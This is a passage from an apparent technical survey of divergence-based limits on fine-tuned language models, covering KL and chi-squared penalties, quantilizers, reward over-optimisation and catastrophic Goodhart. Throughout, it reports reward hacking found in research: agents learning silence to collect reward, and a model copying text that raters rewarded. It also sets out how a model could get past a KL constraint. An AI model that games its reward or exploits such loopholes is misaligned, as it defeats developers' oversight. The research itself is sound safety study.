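"Small" must mean that the ratios are close to 1, which is a stronger condition than little probability moving. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, proves the agreement when the largest ratio tends to 1, and *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) shows that an f-divergence stays within constant multiples of chi-squared when the ratios have fixed limits. For example, if all ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1, KL is between 0.45 and 0.56 times chi-squared, by the Taylor series. The rare behaviour is far from meeting this condition. Only one percentage point of probability moves,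 but the ratio is 10,000, and half the chi-squared divergence is about 600 times the KL.

When modifications to a model are so small that no token's probability rises by more than a few per cent, almost any smooth divergence ranks them the same way. The choice of divergence starts to matter when the ratio of some token's new probability to its old one becomes large.

### What a small KL does rule out

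KL is a better safeguard than the example of the rare behaviour suggests, provided that no single response can do unlimited damage. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation, the largest change in the probability of any behaviour, to at most √(KL/2). If each response has a harm score between 0 and 1, the average score also changes by no more than the total variation. This holds for every such score, including scores for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

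Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare behaviours. At 0.082 nats it allows a change of up to 20 percentage points, but the true maximum for the one-in-a-million behaviour is one point. Sason gives a family of bounds that are tighter here because they grow linearly with KL rather than with its square root. One of them is p ≤ 2q + 0.80 × KL, which limits the same behaviour to 6.5% at 0.082 nats. At 0.001 nats it limits the behaviour to 0.08%, while Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 2.2 percentage points.

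These guarantees are useful only when the KL for the entire response is small. Once the sequence KL reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of 1, the maximum possible. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still gives a limit above 2 nats, but at 5 nats it allows a behaviour's frequency to change by up to 99.7 percentage points. A mean of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens totals 5 nats, so it guarantees almost nothing about how often any particular behaviour occurs.

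The KL divergence also doesn't measure how costly a harmful response is. Suppose the harmful response costs $10 to put right. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average cost per response rises from almost nothing to 10 cents. If it costs $1 million instead, the average rises from $1 to $10,000. The KL is 0.082 nats in both cases, so a developer can't judge whether 0.082 is acceptable without some idea of how much harm the worst response could do.

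When a quantity has no upper limit, a KL budget may not bound its mean. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if the quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, any KL budget above zero permits an arbitrarily large mean. They prove that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 does limit the mean for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

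Chi-squared limits the change in average cost to at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the cost under the reference model, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the $1 million case, the standard deviation is about $1,000 and √χ² is about 10, so the bound is about $10,000, almost exactly the actual increase. But to use the bound, the developer has to know the standard deviation, which depends on one response in a million.

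### Quantilizers

One can start from the guarantee instead of choosing a divergence and working out what it permits. Jessica Taylor did this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, keeping the relative probabilities of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the best 1%.

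A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative cost therefore rises by at most the same factor. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 100 times that of its base distribution. This bound holds even when the cost function is unknown. Relaxing the limit for any action would break the guarantee, since the cost might fall entirely on that action. Among distributions that meet the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

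A 0.01-quantilizer normally has a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. A model limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 38%. The quantilizer has the same average divergence, but spreads it evenly over everything it might do, so it can raise that probability to at most one in 10,000.

The developer gives up performance in return. A 0.01-quantilizer can do no better than a typical choice from the best hundredth of ordinary behaviour, and a stricter one has to stay closer to the average. The guarantee also limits expected harm only to a hundred times that of ordinary behaviour, so it is weaker when ordinary behaviour is already harmful. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems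 about agents that are part of the world they act on, asks how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. For a language model, estimating the error would mean measuring the reference model's rare, serious failures, which is the hard part of the original problem.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. If a quantilizer picks from the better half of the options at each step, no single choice becomes more than twice as probable, but a sequence of 20 choices can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. Since a language model makes a choice at every token, the limit has to cover the whole response.

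In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits the designer's true goal into an explicit reward, which the system optimises, and a hidden reward that nobody wrote down. He found that Taylor's guarantee also requires an upper limit on the hidden reward. Suppose 99% of a demonstrator's actions each lose 1 point of hidden reward and the other 1% each gain 99 points. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer that happens to leave out the valuable 1% loses a point every time. Multiplying all the values by 1,000 makes that loss 1,000 times as large and leaves the average at zero. Carey also shows that when the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

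Carey's experiments also had mixed results. He compared quantilizers with imitation and with reinforcement learning in three simulated games, each with a flawed explicit reward. In one game, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only with the robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the behaviour the theorem covers.

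A developer can enforce a mild limit on how much more probable any response becomes by drawing 100 responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than 100 times as probable, because it must be among the 100 draws to be chosen. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia-style entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, which seems too pessimistic for mild limits. Very small values of q are impractical, though, because the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/q, and there is no established way to train a single model to meet the limit without the extra draws.

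### When the reference model is an imitation

All of these limits are relative to the reference model. If a developer trusts the people whose behaviour the reference model learned to predict, rather than the model itself, staying close to the model may not mean staying close to those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this case in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from the same model and still have an infinite divergence between them. Suppose a person would never recommend whisky for a headache, but an imitator trained on that person's advice gives whisky a probability of 1%. KL(person‖imitator), the direction that ordinary training on text minimises, is only 0.01 nats. A modified model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from it. Yet KL(modified‖person) is infinite, because the modified model sometimes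 recommends whisky and the person never would.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable way of predicting a person's actions. It gives more weight to predictors with short programs, and shifts weight toward those that have predicted well. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
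3. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The second starts with less weight only because its code is longer.
4. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second program has 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first. Adding this up over all the programs, the imitator has to give reward-seeking about one chance in a million once the event occurs.
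5. A model in training can take up that possibility at a cost of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. It pays once, however long it goes on to act, so its mean KL per token falls as the text gets longer.

More training data barely helps. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a KL limit would have to be fairly tight over the model's entire lifetime to prevent it from getting near-maximal reward, which they assume is dangerous when the reward is imperfect.

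The proof limits the probability ratio itself, so the switch produces a divergence of at most 13.9 nats at every Rényi order. Changing the divergence measure would therefore help only if the limit were below 13.9 nats. With a limit of 5 nats, as in the earlier table, KL lets the model make the switch about 41% of the time, while a maximum log ratio of 5 nats lets it do so about 0.015% of the time. Total variation does worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

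To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in written conversations. The unmodified Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over a transcript of 256 tokens. The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher prompted silence from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, and repeating this was an easy way to collect reward. They used most of the allowed divergence in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

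This result is good evidence that a model can settle into a bad pattern through a one-time divergence. With the same total budget and longer conversations, the share of silent turns stayed level or rose, so the mean per token became an even worse guide. The result is weaker evidence for the claim about imitation. A budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee behavior that Mixtral would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing, but they didn't count how many do. Web text includes plenty of blank templates and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned silence from its data instead of failing to rule it out. They also dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward.

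The theorem has gaps when applied to real models. No computer can run the idealised imitator, which Cohen and colleagues name as the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that the imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry as real systems become more careful. That concern is fair, but it doesn't provide a figure for real models. The divergence needed for the switch includes the length of a program that computes the reward. The program is short if the agent just adds up rewards it observes, but in RLHF the reward usually comes from a neural network with a vast number of weights. Unless someone can describe that network briefly, the divergence needed could far exceed any budget in use, and the theorem would then not cover budgets of 10 or 20 nats. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the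 budget, and training might not find it.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the divergence. Their pessimistic imitator keeps every predictor that is still reasonably credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one predictor gives water, tea and whisky 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 38% and 2%, the imitator uses 60%, 38% and 0%. The remaining 2% is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the person it imitates is among the predictors it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. Any KL budget relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the person, and anything the person would never do stays impossible.

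They could not test this imitator because nobody had a practical way to compute it at the time. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of credible predictors, but hesitate to recommend this approach where a failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

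## KL penalties and over-optimised rewards in RLHF

The bounds in the previous section cover every model within a divergence budget, even those training would never reach. RLHF trains towards a single model, the one with the best trade-off between a reward score and a KL penalty, so researchers can work out what that model does and measure how quality changes as training approaches it.

### The penalised reward and the adaptive penalty

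In an early version of the method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on people's choices between pieces of text. For each response y to a prompt x, they reduced the reward model's score r by a multiple of the log ratio between the two models:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − λ × ln( modified(y | x) / reference(y | x) )

The second term, averaged over the modified model's responses, is λ times the sequence KL(modified‖reference). Implementations often spread the second term over the tokens and add the reward model's score only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

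The model that maximises the average penalised reward has a simple form, known as exponential tilting:

optimal(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / λ )

Suppose a faulty reward model scores whisky at 1 in the headache example, and water and tea at 0. The reference model gives whisky a probability of 1%. The optimal model raises this to 2.7% when λ is 1, to 60% when λ is 0.2, and to 99.6% when λ is 0.1. Because the score is in an exponent, a modest error in the reward model can determine most of the output once λ is small enough, unless the wrongly rewarded token has a reference probability of exactly zero.

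Choosing λ in advance is awkward. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted λ as training went on:

1. Measure the current KL and express its distance from the target as a fraction of the target.
2. Cap that fraction at 20% in either direction.
3. Multiply λ by 1 plus a tenth of the capped fraction.

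Each update changes λ by at most 2%, so λ needs about 35 updates to double. The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, far more than the 0.01 in the earlier examples. People preferred the trained model's text to the original's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for cheerfulness. The controller makes the penalty behave much like a constraint, but only on the KL averaged over prompts.

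Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while asking people to judge only its style. Too strong a penalty does harm as well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that people gave poor ratings to models trained with a λ of 0 and with a λ of 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

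### Gold reward rises, then falls

Finding out when optimisation starts to do harm requires comparing the proxy reward with a better measure, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

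They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which, as in the earlier example with 100 draws, keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. Its KL follows from n alone:

KL(best-of-n‖reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If a share u of the reference model's responses score lower than a given response, keeping the best of n makes that response n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable, because the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n keeps gives the formula above, provided that no two responses tie. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. It grows slowly after that, reaching only 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

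With d for the square root of KL(modified‖reference), these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of its training data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the formulas, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL at which the curve peaks for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000.

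The square root can be explained by assuming that the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Exponential tilting then raises the mean score by σ²/λ and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats, so the gain is σ × √(2 × KL). A gain of two standard deviations therefore takes two nats, and a gain of four takes eight. In the experiment, the proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL, and the gold scores fell further and further behind them.

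Some of that shortfall would appear even if the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent noise, because selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for responses whose noise happens to be high. With normally distributed scores, though, this only slows the rise in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy model learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

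### Why equal KL did not mean equal reward

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before the gold reward collapsed. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, where reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the score. Reinforcement learning moves the model in many small steps, and some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. If a model used British spelling in half its responses and American spelling in the rest, and training happens to leave it with only British spelling, that change adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the original model without improving any answer. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar inefficiency in their trained models, which fell well short of the estimated best possible reward at each KL, although longer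 training closed most of the gap.

KL therefore gives smooth, predictable curves within one method but is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. A developer who finds that quality peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n sampling can't set 6 nats as the ceiling for reinforcement learning. Within a method, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

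The comparison also casts doubt on the KL penalty, which acted much like early stopping in these experiments. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but this only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

A gold model can't reveal mistakes in the human ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, 98% of the sentences it wrote were copied whole from the article. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written references 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. No limit on KL would have exposed this shortcut, because the model was producing the summaries that raters rewarded.

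### How much KL the preference data can support

Direct alignment methods train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Over-optimisation still occurs without a reward model because the language model can generalise wrongly from the pairs.

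The 2022 experiments had left one practical question open. More preference data clearly helped, but no clean formula described by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt.

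M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM could answer the new prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so a model can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more KL brings no improvement supported by the data. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, this limit is 7.6 nats. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3 nats.

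To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two were too close to tell apart for that proxy, but √(ln M) fit better for the larger ones. With either fit, the benefit of adding preference data diminishes very quickly.

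The formula is less useful for setting a KL budget. Nobody knows p for real prompts, and the experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the same sampled responses to imitate exponential tilting. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. Since reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, a run limited to 7.6 nats might stop well before it had learned all it could from the data.

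### How common the penalty still is

Most RLHF still uses the KL penalty, as Lambert found, but large training runs in general now vary in whether they use it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Three models are too few to estimate what share of runs drop the penalty, but they show that doing so is no longer unusual.

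The KL penalty may make little difference with rewards that a program can check. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, accuracy was 54.1% with the penalty and 53.3% without it. Such small differences are weak evidence for or against the penalty, and benchmark accuracy would not reveal rare failures.

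Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one, because the penalty can otherwise grow until it outweighs the reward. The reported KL then measures only the drift since the last replacement. In their analysis of repeated RLHF, Gao and colleagues assume that √KL adds up from round to round. If it does, five rounds of 10 nats each leave the model 250 nats from where it started.

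*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* proposes penalising large gradients during training instead of distance from a reference model. In its experiments on human-preference rewards and on mathematics, this worked better than either a KL penalty or no penalty. The method sets no limit on divergence, so a developer who wants one still has to measure drift separately.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

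All the curves so far come from reward models whose scores rarely stray far from the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are more common. They split the proxy reward into the true value of a response plus an error, and proved the result mentioned earlier, that no KL budget above zero limits the mean of a heavy-tailed reward.

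Take a reward whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t², for any t above 1. Its mean is 2. It exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million responses, and when it does, it averages 20,000. Now raise the chance of exceeding 10,000 to one in a thousand and scale everything else down slightly to make room. The rare responses add 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the mean. The KL is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

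With a normally distributed reward, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Moving further into the tail yields even more reward per nat.

| Reward exceeds | Chance under reference | Chance under modified | Added to mean reward | KL(modified‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 nats |
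| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.020 nats |

If the true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is this small, so the huge proxy reward must come almost entirely from error. Users get a model no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

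A Rényi constraint makes the first trade in the table harder to make, since its order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats. But this reward has infinite variance, so an order-2 constraint still allows an unlimited mean in principle, although the mean grows very slowly. By Hölder's inequality, a constraint of any order above 2 does limit the mean.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses per run. If one in 100 million responses from the reference model earned a reward above 10,000, sampling 2 million would give about a 2% chance of finding even one. If training found such responses and began to favour them, rewards of 10,000 would be easy to see in any log that recorded more than the average. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large. They are more worried about runs that hold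 KL at a fixed target, as the adaptive penalty does. With KL fixed and the proxy reward already high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises the proxy reward more than improving ordinary answers does.

### The light-tailed case and its assumption

Kwa and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the true value of the optimal model grows without limit as the penalty weight λ shrinks towards zero. They assumed that the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, that the true value has no upper limit, and that the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

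If the true value and the error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, exponential tilting raises the mean of each by 1/λ. Half the gain in proxy reward is then error, but the other half is a gain in true value, which keeps growing however hard the developer optimises.

In the 2022 experiments, however, gold reward eventually fell. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. For the reward model that overvalues length, the error is largest in very long answers, where quality is also dropping. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate the assumption, and they found that the obvious ways of weakening it make the theorem false. Light tails therefore rule out the extreme trade in the table above, but not ordinary over-optimisation.

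To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Starling's scores on the Llama texts matter more, since a reference model writes text rather than random tokens.

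Sampling can't reach the far tail of the reward distribution, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest score they found was only 2.2, for a sequence the Llama model would almost never write. Producing that sequence in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to restrict the model to the best one in 600,000 of its normal responses.

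This is good evidence for those two reward models, but it doesn't cover newer ones, and the search examined only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Rewards from the outside world may also have heavier tails. For example, a model rewarded with its profit from trading shares would have heavy-tailed rewards, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would restore the guarantee, but the model would then have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

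### Chi-squared preference optimisation

If KL penalises large probability ratios too weakly, a developer can use a divergence that penalises them more. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL and multiplies the sum by a single weight λ. The largest probability ratios then grow only about in proportion to a response's score, whereas under a KL penalty alone they can grow exponentially with it.

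The headache example shows how the two penalties differ. The weights below are chosen so that whisky's probability rises from 1% to 8.7% under either penalty when the reward model scores whisky at 1 and the other tokens again at 0.

| Score for whisky | Whisky under KL penalty (λ = 0.446) | Whisky under combined penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 47% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 27% |

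If the high score is a mistake, the combined penalty limits the damage. But it would restrain a correct, unusual answer in the same way, because it depends only on the ratio.

The χPO method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the tilting formula in reverse. If the model is optimal, each response's reward must equal λ times its log ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. DPO therefore trains the model so that preferred responses have higher log ratios than rejected ones. χPO replaces the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. At a ratio of 10, DPO's expression is 2.3 and χPO's is 12.3, so χPO can represent a strong preference with a much smaller change in probability.

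Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of preference data χPO needs to match a target model grows in proportion to 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. That factor is about 101 for a target that raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. The guarantee holds even if the data covers other models poorly. The amount of data DPO needs depends instead on the worst-covered model that training could choose, even if the data covers the target well.

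The extra computation is small, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, so it may be far too loose to calculate a useful sample size. The best λ also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose λ from data. If λ is too high, the model learns less than the data supports.

### Rényi penalties under heavy-tailed rewards

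Chi-squared corresponds to the Rényi divergence of order 2, and a developer can go further. Zhang and colleagues, whose bound for heavy-tailed rewards appeared in the previous section, worked out the best model under a hard Rényi limit of order α. It gives no probability to responses that score below some threshold t. Above the threshold, it multiplies each reference probability by a power of the excess score:

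optimal(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × (r(x, y) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

At order 2, the factor is the excess score. As the order α grows, the exponent approaches zero and every response above the threshold gets the same factor, as in a quantilizer. Discarding the responses below the threshold makes KL(reference‖modified) infinite, so this limit protects against new behaviour but not against the loss of existing behaviour. Huang and colleagues keep a KL term in their penalty partly because it stops any response's probability from falling to zero.

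Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Because the original proxy scores were light-tailed, they raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign to make the tails heavy. At the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This keeps the ranking of responses the same, but a few extreme scores dominate the training.

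With these inflated rewards and a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, the gold reward usually rose and levelled off. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead. They describe the collapse under KL only for the inflated rewards, so the experiment gives no clear reason to switch penalties for ordinary rewards.

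In a second experiment, the heavy tail arose from an attack. A reward model with a different vocabulary received the language model's token IDs directly, without the prompt, so the language model could find meaningless sequences that happened to score well. Another reward model scored the decoded text to provide the gold reward. With a KL penalty, the targeted reward kept rising after the gold reward began to fall. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the two rewards mostly rose together and then levelled off.

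The attack shows that a modern reward model can have exploitable extremes that ordinary sampling misses. But developers normally convert the tokens to text and include the prompt, which prevents this particular attack.

A more serious weakness of both experiments is that Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1 for every order. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, the higher orders also penalised the same change more strongly. A KL penalty with a larger λ might also have prevented some of the collapse. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each order, or compare models that had reached the same proxy reward.

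### Ordinary reward models, and actions against visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) made a comparison closer to that one, trying a range of weights for each penalty and reporting the penalty's best result. It assumes that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. When the researchers optimised average speed without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster, and the drivers stuck behind them waited indefinitely.

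They proved a lower limit on the true gain, which uses the correlation c between the proxy and true rewards under the reference model. With both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) × χ² ) ) / c

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may not have improved. A developer can calculate this bound only with a good estimate of the correlation, which needs at least some examples of the true reward.

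The divergence in this theorem compares both the situations the two models reach and what they do in them. The usual RLHF penalty compares only their choices in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a controller that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its choices, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The average divergence per step is small even though the effect accumulates, much as a sequence can have a large total divergence with a small mean per token.

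The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visited states and actions | Chi-squared, visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
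| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In RLHF, with ordinary reward models, either penalty was far better than none. Switching from KL to chi-squared raised the best score by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Chi-squared gave steadier results, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and worked over a wider range of penalty weights. That may matter more in practice than the small difference in the best scores, because Laidlaw and colleagues could use the true reward to pick the best weight and a developer usually can't. Their "true" reward for RLHF was a larger reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

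In the insulin task, comparing the states visited instead of the actions taken mattered much more than changing the divergence, and neither penalty on actions improved on the reference policy. The distinction between states and actions disappears for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, because the theory treats the whole response as a single action. It matters again when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because each small change in its behaviour can alter the situations it faces next.

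Penalising visited states is harder to implement because no formula gives their probabilities. The method instead trains a second network to tell the two models' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from that network's outputs. The penalty is therefore another learned score, and the model being trained might exploit errors in it too.

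## Limits on the worst token during training

A KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from the original model. Most reinforcement learning methods also limit distance from the rollout policy, the copy of the model that generated the samples for the current training step. Developers keep replacing the rollout policy with newer copies, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large drift from the original. If a limit stops any token's probability from rising by more than 20% between replacements, the probability could still be 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as high after 50 replacements. That would raise a token's probability from one in 10,000 to about 91%.

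The limits in this section are meant to keep training stable, and none of them caps that total. They matter here because researchers have studied the choice between a mean and a maximum more closely for these limits than for any others.

### Why the theory uses a maximum

In each training step, an optimiser uses responses from the rollout policy to estimate how the reward would change if the current model, the one being trained, gave some tokens more probability. This estimate, called the surrogate, adds up the effect of changing each token separately. It becomes inaccurate when the two models would choose differently more than once in a response, because the first change alters the text that comes before the second.

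If the two models differ at any given token with a probability of at most 1%, they differ at two given tokens with a probability of about one in 10,000. Halving the first figure quarters the second, so the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the divergence. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), turned this argument into a guarantee:

reward of current model ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL(rollout‖current)

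C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

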